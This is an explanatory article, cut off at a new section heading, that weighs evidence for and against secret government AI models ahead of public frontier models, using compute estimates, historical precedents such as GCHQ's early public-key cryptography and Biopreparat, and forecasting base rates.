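# Do Governments Have Secret AI Ahead of the Public Models? The Evidence and How to Test It

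## What "a separate track" could mean

The most capable publicly known AI models come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. Quite a few people outside the field suspect that the US government, or some military or intelligence body within it, already has more powerful models than any company has made. On that view, there is a separate track in which the government secretly develops its own frontier models in parallel with the companies.

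The case for a separate track usually starts from precedent, on the reasoning that AI should be no different from earlier military technologies. In a thread on the discussion site Lemmy, a user called yokonzo recalled that the internet began as a military network, and claimed that military radio and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) were far ahead before the public got them. Other people offer only hearsay that traces back to someone who cannot name a source.

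People who work on AI mostly find the idea implausible. Their usual reply is that a frontier model needs a huge amount of computing hardware, which is hard to hide, and scarce specialists, who already work for the AI companies. Another participant in the Lemmy thread added that the underlying science comes from universities, so officials know nothing that academics don't. But sceptics often grant that agencies may be ahead in some small area close to their own work, and that they very probably have less restricted company models that ordinary customers can't get. Believers and sceptics may therefore disagree less than they think, because "secret government AI" covers several claims and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

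Some sceptics also exaggerate the cost at times. A frontier model does not cost a trillion dollars, so although they are right that no government could spend that much unnoticed, this does not rule out a secret model.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable connections. An algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. The next stage is post-training, which needs less computing but a lot of human labour. Developers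 train the base model further on examples that suit some purpose (fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning).

An agency that wants a model suited to its own documents only needs to fine-tune a company's finished model. An agency that wants to be ahead of the companies must also pre-train its own model, or improve someone else's by more than the companies improve theirs. The second option has become more plausible because, as the same experts note, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer on each question.

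They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that frontier training runs were approaching $1 billion. The US defence budget could cover either sum, so the price of one model does not rule out a secret one. The chips are a harder problem because they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and so are the people who know how to run the training. Companies train new models constantly, so a state programme would have to keep paying for new runs and failed experiments to stay ahead.

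### Secret, classified and unreleased

In the United States, "classified" is a legal status. *Classified National Security Information*, an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. Officials must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which correspond to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A new model that a company built with its own money for its own purposes does not meet the ownership condition just because it is powerful. If the public can't use it yet, it is unreleased, and commercial confidentiality protects it.

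"Secret" in the everyday sense is looser than either word, and it covers two situations that an outside observer has to distinguish. Sometimes officials acknowledge that a thing exists but withhold its contents. In August 2026, for example, the White House announced that it had finished a framework for evaluating AI models, but it would not disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Sometimes nobody acknowledges that the thing exists at all, and "hidden" is the better word for that. A separate track could be classified without being hidden, but the popular suspicion is nearly always about a hidden one.

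A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret material and cut off from the public internet. Commercial technology runs on such networks too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced this to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the US intelligence agencies, which made it possible for Amazon's cloud to handle classified material. If a model runs on a classified network, we can therefore infer roughly who may use it, but not who trained it or how good it is.

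The general suspicion divides into five claims, each of which would leave different traces.

### 1. A state body has trained a general model ahead of every company

Most people who believe in a separate track mean that some agency, or a contractor that works only for it, has pre-trained a better general model than any that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has, even in-house. If so, an observer should find chips on the scale of a frontier company's that don't belong to any known owner, and a building with enough power to run them. Well-known researchers should have left for jobs they don't describe and stopped publishing. There should also be signs of the spending needed to pay for all this.

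If a government had a superior secret model, its officials should also behave differently. An agency with the best model in the world would have little reason to pay for a worse one, and company releases should not startle its officials. In Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, a report from May 2026, US officials appear increasingly alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, then a new model from Anthropic. Their alarm would be surprising if the government had a better model, but it doesn't rule one out, because officials in one department may know nothing about another's classified programme.

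The same caution applies to people who lobby for a state project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) places the American frontier in private laboratories, which it says foreign spies have almost certainly penetrated, and cites a congressional advisory commission's formal recommendation for a new "Manhattan Project". It describes a state project as something still to be built. Most people who know of no secret project would write that way whether or not one existed, so their testimony is only weak evidence that none exists.

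### 2. A state body trains general models that are not ahead

A government might want its own model to control the training data or to be independent of suppliers, rather than to get ahead of the companies. Such a project would leave fairly ordinary traces, such as a supercomputer at a national laboratory, chip orders in the thousands, job advertisements, technical papers and perhaps a published model whose scores anyone can compare with those of the companies' models. Agencies would still buy commercial models for their harder work.

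Staying close behind the frontier has also become cheaper. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. But the method needs an existing teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it cannot directly advance the frontier. A small state programme with a surprisingly good model is therefore weak evidence of a larger and better one behind it.

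In *government's role in AI*, the commentator Lockwood argues that American advances in AI came despite government investment. He also notes that in July 2025 the Department of Energy offered four of its sites to private partners for AI data centres. A guarded building full of chips on federal land may therefore belong to a company, so its location alone doesn't show that it is a state project.

### 3. A state body has narrow systems ahead in one field

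In code-breaking, target recognition and the analysis of intercepted messages, agencies have data that no company is allowed to see. A narrow system may need few chips and a small team, so it would leave almost none of the large traces. An observer might instead see its results, such as an operation that succeeds unexpectedly, or a weakness that outside researchers discover years later and learn somebody had already used. Of the five claims, this one is the hardest to rule out from public information. It should also be the least surprising, and it gives little support to the first claim.

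In 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to give US agencies summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, according to Fortune (2024). The agencies were early to apply a technique that outsiders also knew, for one kind of work. This doesn't show a three-year lead in the technology, because OpenAI had already published text-generating models by 2019. Rhombus later used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. That is a striking success, but one correct prediction can't show whether events the system rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

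### 4. Agencies use government variants of company models

A government variant is a company's model that the company has adapted for official use by hosting it on a classified network, fine-tuning it or loosening its rules about what to refuse. Evidence of such a variant would come from contracts, company announcements and similarities to a public product. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says that the government versions of Claude refuse less when users give them classified material, and that they handle intelligence documents and certain languages better. It does not say that they belong to a newer generation than the public models.

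A variant can still outperform the public model on the work it was built for. It will answer requests that the public version refuses, which can make it seem more intelligent to users. Its answers may actually improve if an agency gives it more computing time per question.

### 5. Agencies have early access to unreleased company models

Government officials can see some AI models after companies finish them but before they go on sale. Reuters reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public and many with reduced safeguards. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to grant access 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had asked for 90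 days.

If officials have only early access to company models, their lead over the public should be short and end when the company releases the model or a rival catches up. It also can't exceed the company's own lead, since officials are never ahead of the company's staff and are often behind them. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, criticizes companies for using their best models internally for months while the government knows little or nothing about them. The institute is an advocacy group that wants more disclosure, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Still, the paper describes companies keeping their models secret from the government as well as the public.

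### Fixing the actor, the capability, the lead and the size

"The government is ten years ahead" can't be tested until someone specifies which government body is ahead and at what. Otherwise, a believer who hears that no agency has bought enough chips can say he meant code-breaking, and one told that code-breaking is a narrow field can say he meant the military in general.

Claims about a separate track are often vaguest about who runs it. In The Cipher Brief, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec warned that China operates models that are not publicly available, so outsiders may underestimate it. His examples were Alibaba and Tencent, which are companies, though under heavy state oversight. Finding an unreleased model at Alibaba would not show that the Chinese armed forces had trained one for themselves, which would leave different traces.

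If a lead means the time between a capability existing in one place and an equal capability being publicly available, then a government ten years ahead in October 2026 had the equal of today's public models in October 2016. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most leading models, in 2017. The government would have had to invent the transformer or something as good before then, keep it secret, and train its models on the far weaker chips of the time.

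A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion about the present. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said in a spoken remark that the computation going into models doubles every four months. Suppose that a secret programme uses the companies' methods and is ahead only because it has more computing power. To be L months ahead, it needs about 2^(L/4) times their computation, which is eight times for one year, 64 times for two, and about a billion times for ten. The doubling rate is unlikely to hold for a decade, and better methods would reduce the computation needed. But to have better methods, the programme would need a secret research community that had outthought the public one, and there should be signs of that community to look for as well.

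A testable version of the claim might be that in October 2026 the National Security Agency has a general model that writes and attacks software as well as the best public model will in October 2027, and that it trained the model on 100,000 modern chips with a staff of 500. The numbers are invented, and a believer can change them, but each change gives him something else to explain. If 100,000 chips turn out not to be missing, he can say 10,000 instead, and then he has to explain how a smaller programme beat the larger ones behind the public models.

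The lead also has to be well beyond what the companies hold in-house to point towards a separate track. The America First Policy Institute said, without giving a source, that undisclosed company models were about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it. An official who has seen a model two or four months ahead of the best public one may therefore have seen a company's next product.

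### Why company models get mistaken for a state lead

In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic had been the first company to put its models on "the classified cloud" and the first to make "custom models for national security purposes" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The next day an anonymous user posted *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead* on the Reddit forum r/singularity, where it received about 1,800 points.

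The argument is roughly that the Pentagon must have a model generations ahead of the public ones. Its premises are that the Pentagon's model is custom-made and runs on hardware that serves a single customer; that companies always have stronger models in-house than they sell, as OpenAI did with a mathematics model it had announced but not released; and that the government threatened Anthropic with emergency powers, which nobody would do over a mere chatbot.

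The author is right that companies hold models back and that more computation per question helps. But in the transcript Amodei never says that the custom models are ahead of the public ones, and a company's having a better model in-house doesn't show that it gave that model to the Pentagon. The government's anger also has a more ordinary explanation. By Amodei's account, officers had told him that losing Anthropic's models would set them back six months, 12 months or longer, and a customer can depend that heavily on a product that isn't secret. Even if the author is right about everything, Anthropic would still have trained the model, so the lead would belong to a company rather than the government.

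The two are easy to confuse because their outward signs overlap. Someone who believes in a hidden state programme expects classified networks, models that the public can't use and officials who hint at remarkable results, but so does someone who thinks that agencies are customers with special terms. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of agencies ordering custom company models is 90% if they have nothing better of their own, and 50% if they have something better. News of such an order then has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 90, or about 0.56, for a superior state model, so it should make the believer slightly less confident.

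## Past cases of states secretly ahead of public science

A reader can use a likelihood ratio to update a starting probability, but has to get that starting probability from somewhere else. In the invented example about custom company models, the ratio was 0.56. Someone who starts out thinking a superior state model is 50% likely should drop to about 36% on learning that agencies order custom company models, while someone who starts at 2% should drop to about 1%. Nearly all of their disagreement comes from what they believed before looking at any present-day evidence. History is the obvious place to look for a sensible starting probability, and people who believe in a separate track are right that states have sometimes been secretly ahead of everyone else.

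### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the American atomic bomb programme in 1942 and had working bombs three years later. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president and had earlier investigated waste in war spending as a senator. The US has therefore hidden a huge programme from the public and most of its own government before.

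The Manhattan Project was ahead in engineering much more than in basic science. Physicists in New York heard in January 1939 that colleagues in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus (Physics Today, 1976). By one account, Enrico Fermi promptly estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would make. Two Soviet physicists independently worked out the conditions for a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). All three authors work at the institute whose founders they praise, but this part of the story is not in much doubt. Nobody outside the project had the factories to separate uranium and make plutonium.

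The best-known attempt to detect the project from public information came from Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Flerov's inference was good. The war had moved many physicists to radar and other urgent work, so he should have expected fewer papers even if nobody was building a bomb. But fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics, and it is hard to see why everyone would drop it at once without a common reason. He was also right about the reason. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in which the army said it wanted to relax its secrecy rules. The statement included a request for the release of research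 that scientists had withheld from journals.

Flerov's letter gets too much credit when people sometimes say it started the Soviet bomb programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Kovalchuk and colleagues point out that Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since autumn 1941, so Moscow knew about it before Flerov wrote. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes Stalin's first small programme of 1942–43 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports. The Russian historians estimate that espionage shortened the Soviet project by about a year. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949, four years after the American one.

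The American public learned of the bomb when the US used it, but the Soviet government had known of the work almost from the beginning. An outside observer today, like Flerov, has no spies. His method depends on researchers normally publishing their work, so it gives a weaker result for AI, where companies now keep quiet about their methods for commercial reasons.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

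Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was difficult for armed forces. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces his solution to a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a phone line on which the person receiving the call adds noise, then subtracts it because he knows what he added. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, and the two callers don't need to share a secret. In January 1970 Ellis circulated a proof inside GCHQ that ordinary encryption could work in a similar way, but he couldn't find a practical method.

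Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, about six weeks after joining the agency. He worked most of it out in his head at home one evening, as he recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

The method in Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, needs only school arithmetic with very large numbers:

- The recipient picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends their product N to the sender.
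- The sender raises the message C to the power N, divides by N, and sends back the remainder D.
- The recipient finds a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ such that Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1.
- D to the power P′ has the same remainder as C when divided by Q, and D to the power Q′ has the same remainder as C when divided by P. Together the two remainders determine C.

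With P = 5 and Q = 7, for example, N is 35. The message 2 is encrypted as 18, the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 35. Here P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. Since 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, the message must be 2. An eavesdropper sees only 35 and 18, and has to find the prime factors of 35 to recover the message. That is easy for 35, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, it is impractically slow with any method known then or now for ordinary computers.

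The entire discovery fitted on about a page. It needed no equipment and no budget, so there was nothing for an outsider to notice.

Academics caught up fairly soon. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976 and published a workable way of agreeing on a key that November. Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson had thought of the same scheme earlier but wrote it up only in August 1976. In April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT circulated what is essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the idea and three and a half for the method. The 24 years that people tend to remember is the time between Cocks's paper and GCHQ's announcement in December 1997, and the method was public for most of that period.

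Insiders also misjudged how far ahead they were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work. A month later they had solved the problem, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the history centre of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. By October an NSA official had recorded in a memorandum that the secret was out. Ellis also concedes that nobody inside the agencies had anticipated one major class of schemes that academics published, although those schemes turned out to be weak.

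GCHQ got little use out of its lead. Its staff seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided that it required too much computation for the computers of the day, a decision Cocks thought was right.

The secret also leaked, and rumours circulated among specialists for years. When Diffie met Ellis in or before 1982, he asked how Ellis had invented the technique. GCHQ published because Cocks was about to give a talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions. The dates come from the agency's own files, and it had some interest in claiming the credit. But Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The 1976 NSA memorandum also supports the claim.

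### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest scientific lead of the four cases involved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which uses tables called S-boxes to replace short strings of bits with others.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks ciphers of this kind by comparing the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If the S-boxes turn certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would, the attacker can gradually work out the key from the pattern.

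Two Israeli researchers, Biham and Shamir, made differential cryptanalysis public in 1990. Their paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but not for the real cipher, which has 16. The cipher's S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random ones would have, which strongly suggested that the designers had known about the method.

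IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew about differential cryptanalysis before it was published openly in 1990. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed this in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, which describes safeguards the team built in from the start. Because of them, an attacker needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, or about a million gigabytes. The journalist Steven Levy has written that IBM's researchers discovered the method in 1974 and that the NSA asked them to keep it secret. By that account, IBM and the NSA were about 16 years ahead of public research.

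Unlike GCHQ's discovery, this one left public evidence in the S-boxes, which anyone could study. Critics knew that the NSA had been involved in the design, and many suspected it of planting a hidden weakness. The agency did know something they didn't, but the S-boxes had been strengthened against attack. The critics' suspicion was more justified about the key length. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, an offline educational library, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by brute force.

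### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Over the next few years it greatly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. Estimates of the programme's total staff are in the tens of thousands, though they rely heavily on the memories of people who left.

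The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed officially hidden for nearly two decades, but outsiders had strong hints well before the end. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so in 1980, while some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers who then visited the city showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

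The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat is a stronger precedent for hiding a large programme than the Manhattan Project, because the Soviet Union hid it in peacetime and for much longer. It is a fairly weak precedent for a state being scientifically ahead. Soviet scientists were generally behind the West in molecular biology, and catching up was one of the reasons for setting Biopreparat up. It led in making weapons out of germs partly because the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969.

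### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

GCHQ and IBM each had to protect an idea that a handful of people could remember, in a field where hardly anyone worked outside government. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat were too large to hide that way. The Manhattan Project relied on wartime censorship and a workforce that mostly accepted not knowing what it was making, while Biopreparat relied on a state that controlled newspapers, borders and careers.

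Even now, a small team at an agency might well find a better way to train AI models and tell nobody. But thousands of people now work on machine learning in universities and companies, so somebody else would probably find the same method in less time than academics took to rediscover Cocks's. Like GCHQ, the agency would also have limited use for its method without the computers to run it, and training a frontier model takes hardware on an industrial scale.

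The comparison with 1942 fails at that scale. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb then. Most of the physicists were at universities, the government was the only customer, and it could gather much of the field into its own laboratories before anybody had a commercial reason to object. With AI, private firms had the talent and the capital first. A government that wanted to overtake them in secret would have to hire specialists away from very well-paid jobs and buy chips that other customers were already waiting for, without wartime powers over industry and the press. This argument is weaker for China, whose government has more of the Soviet kind of control.

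A good cover helped Biopreparat and would also help a secret AI programme. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much alike from outside, and so can two data centres training different models for different owners, so a building's purpose is easier to hide than the building itself. Even objects designed to be hard to see tend to leave some public record. The Federation of American Scientists points to a 148-page sourcebook on American stealth satellites, a classified subject, that Allen Thomson compiled from public sources.

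We can't estimate from four cases how often states are secretly ahead. We know only about the secrets that came out, which makes such leads look rarer than they were. On the other hand, people choose these cases because they are dramatic, and skip the many technologies in which no state had a hidden lead. Still, in none of the four did a state secretly overtake an industry that was already pursuing the same goal with more money and staff. A starting probability of a few per cent therefore seems reasonable for a hidden general model ahead of every company's, although this is a judgement, and half or double that would also be defensible. The precedents are much closer for a narrow system ahead in something like code-breaking, so a probability above 50% seems fair there.

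### Base rates and a forecast

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the one structured attempt so far to estimate how likely the US government is to lead the development of advanced AI. In 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours to discuss the question. The experts' backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

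The organisers asked about AIR-10, their name for a system that would let a leading AI team do in one week the research that would take it ten weeks without modern AI. The speed-up covers better algorithms and designs, but not hardware or the engineering of large training runs. Participants were told to assume that somebody in the United States builds the first such system by the end of 2035, and to give the probability that the project is "US government-led".

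That term applied only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model, acquired the finished model, and was free to decide how to use it. A project would not count if a company built AIR-10 and a law then obliged it to hand over a copy, or if the White House only received daily reports and had the power to halt training. But the engineers could work for a company under contract, provided that officials had the authority to start and stop the work.

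To help the participants, the organisers had collected 35 past American innovations in five classes, each of which resembles advanced AI in some respect.

| Class of innovation | Share led by the US government | Resemblance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects (costing over 0.1% of US GDP) | 78% | Very expensive |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Difficult, with an uncertain pay-off |
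| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Capable of both benefit and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Useful, and profitable, across the economy |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% | Same field |

The answer depends heavily on which row one puts AI in. If all five rows count equally, the organisers' statistical tool gives a 59% probability of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. With so few cases, reclassifying one could shift the share in a small class by ten points or more.

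The participants' final estimates were well below the tool's. Their median estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the historical data, most only slightly.

They divided the 34% among five scenarios. They gave 14% to a consortium of several laboratories under government coordination, 9% to a single contractor, 4% to the government taking over a company's project midway, and 3% to the government legally compelling a company to do the work. Only 4% went to a government laboratory building the system itself from beginning to end, the scenario closest to what most believers in a separate track have in mind. Four participants argued that government laboratories were far behind the industry in computing power and especially in talent. If there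 was a government-led project, they thought it 46% likely that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

The 34% comes from a question about a system that somebody might build at any time up to 2035. A consortium that the president publicly announces in 2030 would count, but a hidden project that exists today and loses the race to a company would not. The chance that a secret project exists now could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

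The historical shares have a similar problem. They measure how often the government led, and it often leads openly, as it did with the Apollo programme. The 23% for AI is the least useful share for finding secrets, because the organisers counted only models with more than 1,000 citations, which rules out any hidden model. It does suggest that private firms and universities have usually led in AI in the public record, and that the large government shares for bombs and megaprojects don't automatically apply to AI.

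### "Generative AI" three years before ChatGPT

The nearest thing to a modern precedent is Rhombus Power's work for US agencies in 2019, in an operation called Sable Spear. If the agencies had something like ChatGPT that early, the starting probability of a few per cent would be too low.

The operation looked for people and companies in the illegal Chinese trade in fentanyl, an opioid. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious business than human analysts had found alone. These figures compare the system with unaided people, not with other software available in 2019. They also seem to measure how well the system found connections in data from the internet and the dark web, which is a different task from generating text. There is no measure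 of the quality of the evidence summaries, which were the generative part.

Bajak doesn't name the model or describe any test of it. His named source for the operation is Brian Drake, who coordinated it as the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI and so had reason to be proud of it. "Generative AI" is broad enough to include OpenAI's GPT-2, which was already public in 2019 and could write fluent paragraphs but often became incoherent. A program that wrote passable summaries of case files could have been no better than GPT-2.

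There was also little secrecy. The data were unclassified, and officials publicised the results and even shared them with the Chinese authorities. But no one reported until 2024 that part of the software had been generative. By then thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that ran on models from several commercial suppliers. That would be an odd choice for agencies with a three-year lead in the same technology, though another office could still have a better system.

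Sable Spear is very weak evidence that governments have secret AI ahead of the public models. Agencies hire contractors to try new software whether or not a secret frontier model exists, so a report like this is about equally probable either way. Showing a real lead would take more specific evidence, such as a sample of the system's output, dated 2019, that GPT-2 could not have matched on the same documents.

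## Models that US government bodies build or train themselves

US government bodies train AI models and announce much of this work. The public record up to December 2026 consists mostly of scientific models from the Department of Energy's laboratories, chatbots that the armed services built from published models, and company models tuned for official use. It is good evidence that state bodies train models that are not ahead of the companies', and that agencies use government variants of company models. It gives some support to the idea that an agency could have a narrow system that is ahead in one field. It has little bearing on whether agencies get early access to company models. Nothing in it points to a general model ahead of every company's, although a hidden programme would not appear in the public record.

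### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy would be the obvious place for the US government to train a frontier model itself. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, employ thousands of scientists with security clearances and run some of the fastest computers in the world.

In November 2025 President Trump put the Department of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. By July 2026 its consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities (Burt, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, 2026). Researchers sent in more than 5,000 proposals, and the department had started 297 projects by the end of the first year (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*). Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and national laboratories lead 87 (TechNews, *美國能源部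 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破*, 2026). Hiding anything in a programme with so many outsiders would be difficult, though they will presumably see little of the work on one of its official challenges, which is to design weapons systems faster.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announces 18 more research projects. Readers could easily mistake the title for an admission that the department has something extraordinary, because the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

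Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is the first large computer that the department has added for Genesis. It opened to scientists in November 2026. It has "more than 4,000" chips according to the laboratory, and about 4,030 according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, which divided the machine's peak speed by that of one chip. About half of the computing time goes to Genesis and the rest to the chipmaker AMD, which shared the cost. A larger Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The NNSA, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, plans two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

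| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Status in late 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Running | Classified nuclear weapons simulation |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | Open since November | Half Genesis, half AMD |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned | Weapons work and other science |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | Due in 2028 | Science |
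| Genesis supercomputing centre | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | Seeking investors in July | Science, engineering and medicine |

Lux has the computing capacity of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (10,000 "H100-equivalents") and El Capitan about 44,000, based on the manufacturers' peak speeds for the kind of arithmetic used in AI training. Companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier model, so El Capitan is at the lower end of that range and Lux is well below most of it.

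Suppose a laboratory gave a whole machine to one training run for 90 days and reached 40% of its peak speed, which would be a good result. Lux would then perform about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and El Capitan about 1.4 × 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Lux could therefore just about repeat GPT-4's training run, more than three years after OpenAI did it. El Capitan could have trained a model using an amount of computation between those two, but it could not have overtaken the companies on computing power alone.

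Other users would also notice a run like that. On Lux it would take about 1.1 million node-hours (a node is a server with eight of the chips), which is more than 60% of what Genesis gets in a year. The run would be easier to hide on El Capitan, where users already do secret work, but the three weapons laboratories that share it would each lose three months of simulations.

The Genesis work that AMD lists for Lux is much more specialised. One project plans the design and maintenance of fusion power plants, and another forecasts river flow and water temperature in the Tennessee Valley. A third is a "foundation model factory" that makes custom models for materials and manufacturing, such as models that design the fine structure of 3D-printed alloys. These may well be the best models in the world for their purposes, but they are not general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT.

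The laboratories have also experimented with large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge described how to train a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable connections, on 3,072 of the processors in Frontier, an older supercomputer. They were measuring speed and did not train the model to completion. Argonne's AuroraGPT, a family of models for science, is far smaller. Its developers have described a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version needed about 8 × 10²² operations, about 1/240 of the estimate for GPT-4.

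The Department of Energy's plans for language models are fairly public too. In August 2026 it invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is listed in the news items on its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025). If the models are as open as the name implies, anyone will be able to test them against the companies' products.

Only the planned centre at Argonne would have as many chips as a frontier company might use for one model. Nvidia and the department announced a machine of that size for Argonne in October 2025. Nine months later the laboratory was still asking industry how to build and pay for its centre, and estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months (Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The search for private money suggests that the department can't easily pay for 100,000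 chips out of its ordinary budget. This is only weak evidence against a hidden machine, because a government that had secretly bought 100,000 chips might still want an open one for its scientists.

### DARPA, IARPA and the armed services

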